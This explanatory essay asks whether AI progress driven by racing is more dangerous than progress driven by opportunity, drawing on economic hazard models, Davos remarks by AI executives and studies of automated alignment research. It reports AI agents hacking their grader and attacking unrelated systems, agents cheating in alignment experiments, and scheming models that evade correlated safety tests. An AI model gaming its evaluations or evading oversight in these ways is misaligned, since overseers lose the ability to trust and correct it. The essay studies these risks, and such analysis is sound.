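# Whether rapid AI progress driven by opportunity is less dangerous than racing

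## What separates a race from progress driven by opportunity?

Frontier developers are the companies, and any state projects, that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems at a given time. Today they include a handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their systems are improving fast. The research group Epoch AI tracks the pace, meaning the capability gained per unit of calendar time, with an index that scores many models on one scale. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

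Many researchers, and the heads of some AI companies, think that AI could cause a catastrophe. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), gives the examples of an AI that improves itself beyond human control and an AI that helps malicious people build a deadly pathogen. If dangers like these are real, the speed of AI progress may matter a great deal, and so may the reason for it. A company may hurry because a competitor is close behind, or because the next advance is affordable and worth having. The two can look alike to outsiders because the company may buy the same chips and release products on the same dates in either case. People disagree about whether they are equally dangerous.

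### The counterfactual test

A developer is racing to the extent that it develops faster than it would if its rivals were slower or absent. The speed that would remain without them is opportunity-driven progress. A rough test is to ask whether this developer would slow down if its rivals did. Suppose that a company gains 14 index points a year and would gain 9 if nobody were chasing it. Then 5 points a year are racing and 9 are opportunity. (The 9 is invented; nobody has measured it for any company.)

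A contest motive underlies the 5 points. It is the gain from arriving before a rival, as distinct from the gain from simply arriving sooner. A cancer drug found a year sooner saves the same patients whoever finds it, but a customer who always buys the best model on the market benefits only the company that is ahead.

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, two heads of frontier developers faced something close to this test. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. He replied, "I think so," according to an account by the writer Robert Wright that New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reprints.

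Hassabis also appeared on stage that week with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly everything a human mind can. Amodei thought it might be one or two years away, Hassabis five to ten. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace than even his own forecast might be good, though it would take coordination, and Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline to his own. When the moderator pointed out that Amodei could just slow down, he said he could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. He added that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the only competition left would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident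 the two of them could work that out.

Reports of the week tend to confuse these exchanges. Fudenberg and Koh attribute the words "I would prefer that" to Amodei, as does Transformer's newsletter article *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. But transcripts from the Forum and A Letter a Day attribute them to Hassabis, who was answering a remark about AGI taking a little longer. So Hassabis backed a universal pause, while Amodei backed a slower pace.

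Taken literally, these answers suggest a lot of racing, since reaching AGI in five to ten years instead of one to two would mean moving at about a fifth of the pace Amodei expected. But executives can wish for the world to go more slowly without planning to slow their own companies, and they lose nothing by saying so. Reaching AGI in five years would also still be fast, so a developer could give up all the speed that comes from competing with rivals and still move quickly.

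Asking whether a company would slow down if its rivals did can also mislead. The company might carry on because it could then pull ahead, so it would answer "no" even though its reason was competition. Asking what it would do if it had no rivals avoids this problem. Fudenberg and Koh separate the two comparisons in their model, where one benchmark is a monopolist and the other is a firm that treats its rival's technology as frozen at the present level. The second firm never stops earlier than the monopolist, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress does not lower, and may raise, the proportional return on a firm's own progress.

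Removing a developer's rivals altogether would also change its speed for reasons unrelated to fear of losing, because rivals publish ideas, train staff who later change jobs, and bid up the price of chips. The cleanest version of the test therefore holds those inputs fixed and removes only the fear. Nobody can run that experiment, so the test is good for defining racing but rather poor for measuring it.

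### Where speed comes from without a rival

Growing computing power is one source of opportunity. Amodei said at Davos that a model's capability rises steeply with computing power, and that revenue rises steeply with capability. By his figures, Anthropic's revenue went from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $10 billion in 2025. Even a company with no competitors would find that growth hard to ignore.

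Sometimes a new method makes the next step easier. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. By Epoch AI's measure, the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models that do not reason in this way. The companies were already competing before September 2024, so the new method seems to explain the gap better than any new rivalry does.

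The benefits AI could bring people would be worth having early even if only one laboratory were developing it. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. He said in Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* that the company's goal is a technology that cures "hundreds of diseases". Amodei speaks of curing cancer and eradicating tropical diseases.

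The source that has drawn most attention in late 2026 is AI that speeds up AI research. Models write code and run experiments, which helps to produce better models, which do more of the same. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent months examining how far this had gone at Anthropic. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the findings, Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI doing research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that helps to build its own successors.)

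Outsiders cannot fully check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Whether the motive was commercial secrecy or safety, the redaction makes sense only if Anthropic was thinking about its rivals.

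Anthropic has a formal threshold for this kind of speed, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress must run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be automation rather than extra computing power or other inputs. The threshold distinguishes between technical causes of speed but doesn't address why the company pursues them.

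### One company, both causes

Google DeepMind shows how hard it is in practice to separate a race from progress driven by opportunity. It began rolling out Gemini 4 Argon to selected users at the end of September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the model 53 points on its intelligence index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model outside its lighter "Flash" class. The main takeaway was that Google was back among the top three.

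Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research and development end to end, and that humans remained involved even where AI had automated some components. Argon still scored above the trend. Google attributed the above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026).

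By the end of November, Hassabis's successor was calling self-improvement a significant factor in the laboratory's better standing and faster releases, according to an interview relayed by Faridi (2026) in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability Advancements*. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier account. Perhaps AI was helping in many places without yet shortening the whole process, or perhaps things changed within two months.

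Both accounts explain how Google went faster, but not why it wanted to. A developer might add computing power and reorganise because it feared being left behind or because it saw a good investment. There is evidence for both motives. At Davos, Hassabis said that getting back to the top of the leaderboards meant restoring "intensity and focus" and a start-up mentality across the organisation. In a memo quoted by Turing Post, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin declared that "the final race to AGI is afoot" and prescribed 60-hour weeks. As evidence of the investment motive, The Next Web reports that DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, described the industry's spending as a bet on machines that improve themselves, and admitted that present revenues do not sustain it. A monopolist might make the same bet, though perhaps with less money and less hurry.

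Revenue is just as mixed. A chief executive might see customers' willingness to pay as an opportunity, but still have to compete to keep those customers. Amodei's confidence about Anthropic's future income rested on producing the best models in the areas it focuses on, which means producing better models than its competitors.

### Hazard, state risk and step risk

Arguments about speed and danger rely on a few ideas from probability and economics, including the hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard is 1 percent, the chance of getting through twelve months without a catastrophe is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 0.89. The cumulative probability of catastrophe over the year is therefore about 11 percent, slightly less than 12 because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe happened earlier. A hazard of 2 percent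 lasting six months also gives about 11 percent, so halving the length of a dangerous period doesn't reduce the total risk if the hazard doubles.

In that sum, danger builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this state risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The chance of an asteroid strike, for example, grows with every year of waiting. Bostrom contrasted it with step risk, the danger of making a transition, however long it takes, such as crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

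Suppose that each new index point carries a 1 percent chance of disaster. Fourteen points then carry about a 13 percent chance, whether the world covers them in one year or in two. Fudenberg and Koh's model treats risk in a similar way, since a disaster can be thought of as the most advanced technology crossing an unknown threshold. Their firms all advance at one fixed speed, so racing affects only how far they go before stopping. But the risk per point can differ from one course of development to another. Developers who can detect dangers ahead have a good reason to go slowly, and those who can't have much less reason to.

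### Externality and equilibrium

A developer can take too much risk even without a rival. Suppose a company's next model is worth $100 million to it but has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that would cost the world $100 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, ten times the gain. But a company cannot lose more than it has. If it is worth $5 billion, its own expected loss is only $50 million, less than the gain, so it goes ahead. The other $950 million is the hazard externality, the part of the expected damage that the developer ignores because it falls on others.

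Rivals add a different problem, which economists study through equilibrium, a situation in which each side's choice is its best given what the other is doing. In a simple example, two developers can each go slow or fast. The table shows one developer's payoffs in made-up units, and its rival faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer goes slow** | 10 | 1 |
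| **Developer goes fast** | 8 | 4 |

Each developer does best by matching its rival's pace, since going slow against a slow rival yields 10 rather than 8, and going fast against a fast rival yields 4 rather than 1. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both go slow and one where both go fast, and the developers can get stuck in the worse one simply because each expects the other to hurry. If the payoff for overtaking a slow rival rises from 8 to 12, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which going fast is better whatever the rival does and both developers end up with 4 when they could have had 10.

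In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's response to its rival depends on the level of risk. When risk is low compared with the profit from further progress, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* places the real industry in the first situation. More than 1,200 employees in the industry have signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, citing "intense competitive pressure". Hassabis's "I think so" is compatible with both versions of the table, since 10 beats 4 in each. Chang did not ask him what Google would do if its rivals had already stopped, which is the answer needed to tell the two versions apart.

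### Three views, and four ways the cause could matter

One view is that rapid progress reduces safety whatever drives it. Testing, research and lawmaking take calendar time, and a lone developer leaves as little time for them as competing developers would at the same pace.

Another view is that the danger comes from rivalry. Developers who fear losing cut safety work and continue despite warning signs, while developers moving just as fast for other reasons would be free to take care.

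The third view is that racing can help if it keeps safety-focused developers at the frontier, because if they held back, less careful developers would take their place and make the most important decisions.

These views differ on how the reason for rapid progress could affect its danger. Most simply, rivalry may make everyone move faster than opportunity alone would. In that case, the harm comes from the added speed, and two developers moving equally fast are equally dangerous whether rivalry or opportunity drives them.

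The cause of rapid progress might also change the safety share, the fraction of a developer's resources that goes to safety. A company with 1,000 researchers, 200 of them on safety, could speed up by moving 100 safety researchers to capability work, which would cut the share from 20 percent to 10. It could also speed up by doubling its whole staff, including safety researchers, which would keep the share at 20 percent.

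A race also makes it harder for a developer to end the danger by stopping. If a lone developer finds signs that the hazard has jumped from 1 percent a month to 5 percent, it can halt, and the danger from further development ends. If a rival is still advancing, the developer that halts loses its position and much of the danger remains. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard disappears only when every firm has stopped.

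Finally, a contest can change who leads. A careful developer with a six-month lead over its nearest rival could spend five of those months on testing and still be first, while a careless one could use them to build the next model.

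## Why might speed be dangerous even without a rival?

If speed itself is dangerous, a company with no rivals could still build powerful systems before anyone knew how to control them. Having no rival would help only if it led the company to slow down or take more care.

### Why safety work takes time

Much safety research concerns alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Carlsmith argues that this research needs enough time at each stage of development for people to make sure the next AI systems won't destroy humanity. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but speaks for himself in the essay. He thinks handing alignment research to AI would help a lot, because human researchers are scarce and slow, but that it would still matter how much time the AI systems had.

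Adding researchers speeds up safety work only up to a point, because some steps need the results of earlier ones. Researchers have to find a fault in a model, work out a fix, retrain the model, and then check that the fix holds in new situations. Different teams can study different faults at the same time, but they can't check a fix until the model is retrained.

The order of steps matters even more if each generation of AI helps make the next one safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes such a plan. Agent 0 helps produce evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden objective. Agent 1 then does the same for Agent 2, and so on. If people put Agent 1 to work before the evidence about it is sound, they can't trust its work on Agent 2 either.

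In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) says he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. He writes that a pause made little sense when people called for one in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. In his view, the models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

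Two developments persuaded Amodei. One was that AI began to speed up the development of its successors, which he dates to about the summer of 2026. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The attacks hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

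Amodei adds that commercial competition can make the risks worse, and his proposed plan ranges from outside evaluators in each company to coordination between governments. But his argument for needing time would apply equally to a monopolist, because a misaligned swarm of AIs is just as dangerous when its developer has no competitors.

His argument also implies that some progress was good for safety, since researchers could not have learned much from the models of 2023. It supports slowing down while models are capable enough to be worth studying but not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

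### Why institutions fall behind

People who make laws and respond to crises also need time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do research would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

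If a century of events were compressed into a decade, the number of nuclear close calls would stay the same. The danger would increase because people would have a tenth of the time to handle each one.

If everything sped up equally, including human thought, the same events would happen sooner. But MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that technology would speed up while people and institutions mostly would not. They compare this to living through the last century while awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings, a period that inventing the vaccine faster would not have shortened.

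Rapid progress could bring longer lives and great wealth, and MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that it would be worse overall than progress at the usual pace. But they think that human brains and institutional schedules would limit how quickly people could decide well, even if AI advisers improved decisions.

Amodei made a similar argument about legislation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a few months before he called for a slowdown. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In the years Congress can take to act, he wrote, AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He worried that governments' early actions were at least a year out of step with the technology.

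Lawmakers who start earlier might write bad laws. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so early rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst dangers. This is a version of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

Faster progress leaves less time between when a danger becomes clear and when it becomes critical. Suppose those points are 20 points apart on Epoch AI's capability index. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, lawmakers have about 17 months to respond. At twice that pace, they have less than nine, so a legislature that needs a year would no longer act in time, whether or not the developer had a rival.

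### An equation for the hazard

The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts the relation between speed and danger into an equation. His model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The hazard at any moment is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

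| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F | The capability of the most advanced AI, from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end |
| dF/dt | The rate of change of F, which is the pace of progress: capability gained per month |
| h(F) | State hazard: the danger per month of having a model of capability F in use, before any protection |
| k(F) | Step hazard: the danger per unit of capability gained, before any protection |
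| S | The stock of safety knowledge that researchers have built up |
| e^(−S) | The fraction of the danger that remains, where e is about 2.718. It is 1 when S is 0, and one half when S is about 0.69 |

The equation applies equally to a lone developer. Gan later adds rivals to the model to work out how much of developers' speed comes from competition.

Without S, the equation would imply that faster development is safer. To use invented numbers, suppose a stretch of development lasts one month at full speed and carries 2 percent state hazard and 2 percent step hazard, for a total of 4 percent. At half speed it lasts two months, so the state hazard doubles to 4 percent while the step hazard stays at 2 percent. The total rises to 6 percent because the world spends longer with a dangerous model and still takes the same step.

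Slowing down helps if researchers learn enough in the extra time. Gan supposes that a developer puts 5 percent of its computing power into safety research, which adds 0.086 to S each month. A year adds about 1.03, which multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. If the developer in the example starts its slow stretch with an extra year of safety knowledge, the 6 percent falls to about 2.1 percent, roughly half the danger of going at full speed.

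Much therefore depends on the 0.086, which Gan derived from a scenario rather than from measurements of safety research. The scenario comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In it, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance falls to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan represents that policy as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to have that effect. The 0.36 is therefore the forecasters' judgement in another form, not additional evidence for it.

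The 75 percent is also a judgement, and a high one. Gan (2026) notes in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, that one group of forecasters put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent.

### The value of a month

Gan calls the benefit of a little more delay the value of a month, V. Let x be the share of computing power that a developer spends on capability research, and let H be the cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazard over the takeoff period. Raising x slightly changes H and saves time. V is the increase in H divided by the number of months saved, or equivalently, the amount by which H falls if development takes one month longer.

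At full speed in Gan's scenario, V is 8.3 percent, so an extra month lowers H by 0.083. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 percent chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39, and the extra month reduces that chance to about 73 percent. V can also be negative, for instance if all the danger is a constant state hazard, because a longer takeoff then only adds exposure.

The 12-month pause shows why V is positive in the scenario. At the start of the takeoff period, AI is still weak enough that waiting a year adds only 0.018 to H, and the knowledge gained in that year cuts the later hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. Almost all the danger still lies ahead when the pause begins, because Gan assumes that three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the last 3 of the 18 months, when AI is most capable and improving fastest.

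Developers may find it hard to gain those months just by doing less research. In the model, cutting a developer's research share from 50 percent of its computing power to 25 lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22. The developer's total computing power keeps doubling every six months, so 25 percent of it soon supports as much research as 50 percent did before.

### A lone developer with a limit on risk

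In the companion paper, Gan considers a single developer and a regulator who promises that the hazard will never exceed about 5 percent a month and that no advance will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The deadline exists because of a foreign rival, but the rival makes no decisions in the model.

Without protection, the last and most capable model in the scenario has a state hazard of 2.82 a month, a rate at which one would expect a catastrophe within about 11 days. This hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge must halve it about 5.8 times. At the usual rate of learning, each halving takes about eight months, so the whole task takes about 47. A developer at full speed would reach this model in only 18 months, with much less than half the knowledge it needed.

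Devoting more computing power to safety research has a limited effect. If the developer put all its computing power into safety research, 20 times the usual amount, it would learn only 2.74 times as fast. This is because Gan assumes that half of ordinary learning, such as watching how released models behave, needs no dedicated computing power, and that the other half has diminishing returns. At that rate, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them together would take at least 17.2 months.

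That fits within the 30 months allowed (the usual 18 plus the 12 of delay). But if the productivity of safety research is less than 0.57 times Gan's fitted value, the learning alone takes more than 30 months, and no plan makes it possible to keep both promises.

One workable plan is to spend a year entirely on safety and then follow the normal development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the developer can repeat the path using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. The developer keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. Even at that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent.

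Nobody knows whether real safety research is above or below these thresholds. As Gan points out, nobody has measured how much a month of it reduces the hazard.

### How much time would be enough?

This uncertainty helps explain why people who agree that time is valuable ask for very different amounts of it. Amodei hopes for a year or two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still opposes stopping but wants developers to "slow down enough to navigate it safely", and he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

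In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, argues that reducing the risks to a very low level would require many years of slowdown. He does not think researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the work.

Gan's numbers give some support to both Lifland and Amodei. In the scenario, a one-year pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 40. By the same calculation, a two-year pause cuts it to about 18 percent, and reaching 5 percent takes almost four years, which favours Lifland. But this assumes the usual safety effort. If the developer moved its computing power from capability research to safety, it would learn about 2.16 times as fast and could reach 5 percent in around 19 months. Amodei's year or two might be enough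 if developers used it very well and safety research were as productive as Gan assumes.

Anthropic's first concrete step is much smaller: after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and a first small step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

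He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. The waiting periods would then total at most 12 weeks. At Gan's rate of learning, 12 weeks would cut later hazard by about a fifth, which would help but is far less than anyone in this debate says is needed.

### Can safety research keep up?

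The argument so far depends on less time meaning less safety, which is false if safety research speeds up as much as capability research. If AI made both three times as fast, developers would reach each level of capability with the same safety knowledge as before but spend only a third of the time there. The faster path would then be safer by Gan's equation.

There is good evidence that AI speeds up capability research. METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic has doubled, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives earlier figures from inside the company. By May 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

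The company also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

AI has also produced impressive results in safety research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, much as humans may one day have to supervise AI smarter than they are. The strong model scores 0 if it does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it can. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude then reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

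The best method also worked on mathematics, scoring 0.94, but worked less well on coding, scoring 0.47. But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems it uses to train its commercial models, the improvement was not statistically significant. Some of the agents also cheated. One ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model give whichever answer came up most often.

A larger study four months later was more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known faults to reduce in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). The agents proposed training methods, tested them and built on those that scored well. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried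 over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for a human.

The comparison favors the agents more than it appears to. The humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues also caught and excluded cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs. Still, the results are strong evidence that AI can cheaply speed up safety research in which a test shows whether a method worked.

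It is much less clear that AI can speed up the rest. In capability research, Bowkis and colleagues argue, developers can usually train a model, score it, adjust the training and repeat. In alignment research, they can't safely release a powerful AI to see whether it does something terrible, so they have to study weaker models or artificial situations and judge what the results imply about the powerful one. AI that learns from human approval may also learn to produce research that looks right to reviewers, so its remaining mistakes will tend to be ones they miss.

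Agents built from the same model may also share blind spots. Suppose each of ten safety tests has a 50 percent chance of missing a scheming AI. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. If they all have the same weakness, the chance is 50 percent, and the other nine tests add only false confidence. Researchers in other sciences often correct such errors by trying again, but here a mistake could let a dangerous AI loose before anyone noticed the mistake.

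Bowkis and colleagues argue that the problem exists but don't measure how large it is. The experiments don't establish its size either, because both research teams deliberately chose problems that were easy to score. Anthropic hopes that better methods for training strong models with weak ones could eventually train agents to do work that is harder to score, but it has not shown this yet.

Safety research may fall behind capability research even if AI greatly speeds up part of the safety work. Suppose a safety project takes six months of experiments, then six months for people to interpret and check the results. If AI makes the experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 6.6 months instead of 12, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant experiments would only make it twice as fast, so safety research would still fall behind if capability research became three times as fast.

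Capability research has slow human steps too. Anthropic expects human review to hold up AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. A developer that skips some of that review can still tell from benchmarks whether a new model is more capable. But if it skips checking its safety research, it has no comparably reliable way to tell whether the model is safer.

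## When does slower progress fail to reduce risk?

Slowing down makes AI safer only if people learn something useful in the extra time, and learn it fast enough to make up for the dangers of waiting. Several economists and philosophers argue that this often doesn't happen, or that the delay does more harm than it prevents. Their arguments apply to a lone developer as much as to companies in a race.

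### Waiting without learning

A dangerous model still poses a risk while its developer waits. Gan's equation includes this risk as the state hazard, which only safety knowledge offsets. When Gan sets the rate of safety learning to zero, each month of delay raises the total hazard at every level of research effort. In that case, neither competing companies nor a regulator in charge of all of them would want to slow down.

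Even if developers learn about safety during a pause, it can come too late to reduce risk. In Gan's scenario, a month of ordinary safety research cuts the remaining hazard by about 8 percent, but a pause also adds a month of exposure to danger from the current model. Fifteen months into the 18-month takeoff period, a one-month pause adds about 0.05 to the cumulative hazard and removes about 0.09. The two effects cancel out if the pause starts less than a month later. A pause at the end adds more than 0.5 and removes nothing, because Gan assumes that the danger is over once AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer that moved its research computing power to safety during the pause would learn faster, so it could usefully pause somewhat later.

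*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) assumes that humanity faces some background risk every year, and that launching a superintelligent AI carries a one-off risk that shrinks as safety research advances. It makes sense to wait as long as another year of research raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the background risk lowers the chance of surviving that year. If the background risk is 0.2 percent a year, and the launch risk starts at 10 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best plan is to wait about 16 years, until the launch risk is just under 2 percent. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

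### Growing out of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological progress usually improves humanity's chance of long-term survival, even if it raises the danger for a while.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the world passes through a series of technology levels, each with its own hazard. The total danger is the sum of each level's hazard multiplied by the time spent there, so moving twice as fast halves it. Stopping is the worst choice, because a hazard that stays above zero forever makes catastrophe eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine resetting the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower than it is now, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the reset were repeated enough times, one standoff would presumably end in disaster.

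This model gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will ever be safe. If it won't be, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a society that can pay for safety:

hazard = c × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, x is the share of potential output that people consume rather than give up for safety, and c, α and β are constants. In the paper's numerical example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and consumption stays the same, x halves and the hazard is multiplied by 2 × ¼, or one half. A society that spends all its new wealth on safety therefore becomes safer as it advances.

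Poor societies have better uses for money than safety, but as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. The hazard therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a curve of the same shape for inequality. In their model, survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer.

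In their example, the hazard today is 0.1 percent a year, technology grows by 2 percent a year, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. A sudden leap of ten years' progress skips ten years of danger, but raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. The gain would disappear if the leap itself had a little over a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and people who worry about AI usually think building it is far riskier than that.

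Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider step risk. Speed makes no difference if each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster, but faster progress can increase the risk if developing several technologies at once is more dangerous than developing them one by one. In their 2025 revision, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

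Their argument depends on protection speeding up along with everything else. They give a counterexample in which the hazard is technology multiplied by (1 + t)^(−2), where t is time and the second factor stands for policies and tools that improve with time but not with faster technological growth. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard adds up to 2 over the whole future, which leaves about a 14 percent chance of survival. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and survival is impossible. The fear about AI looks much more like this counterexample than like the main model, since AI capability may speed up while laws and safety checks don't.

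The Kuznets curve also depends on somebody choosing safety on behalf of everyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that the curve applies to an economy where humans are still in charge, and that a lack of coordination could prevent it. In a 2019 online discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that fear of being conquered or outcompeted can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich people are. If he is right, the reason for rapid progress matters a lot, because a world that grows rich by pursuing opportunities might spend more of its wealth on safety, while rivals might spend theirs on overtaking each other.

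### Stored-up capability

A pause may also fail to reduce risk if chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody develops new AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writes that AI could leap forward when such a pause ends, which he thinks might be riskier than steady progress. People would also have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause would last until dangerous AI could run on consumer hardware, where no government could control it.

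In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 40. That estimate assumes that computing power also stops growing during the pause. If it instead kept doubling every six months, the developer would resume with four times as much and finish in about 11 months what would otherwise have taken 18. By Gan's equation, the chance of catastrophe would then be about 52 percent, so the added computing power would undo about a third of the pause's benefit.

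The pause would still be better than no pause, unless the faster restart made each step more than two and a half times as dangerous. Gan assumes that a step is equally dangerous at any speed, but Bostrom disputes this. No measurements settle the question. Bostrom's view seems plausible if developers need months of experience with one model to notice what might go wrong with the next.

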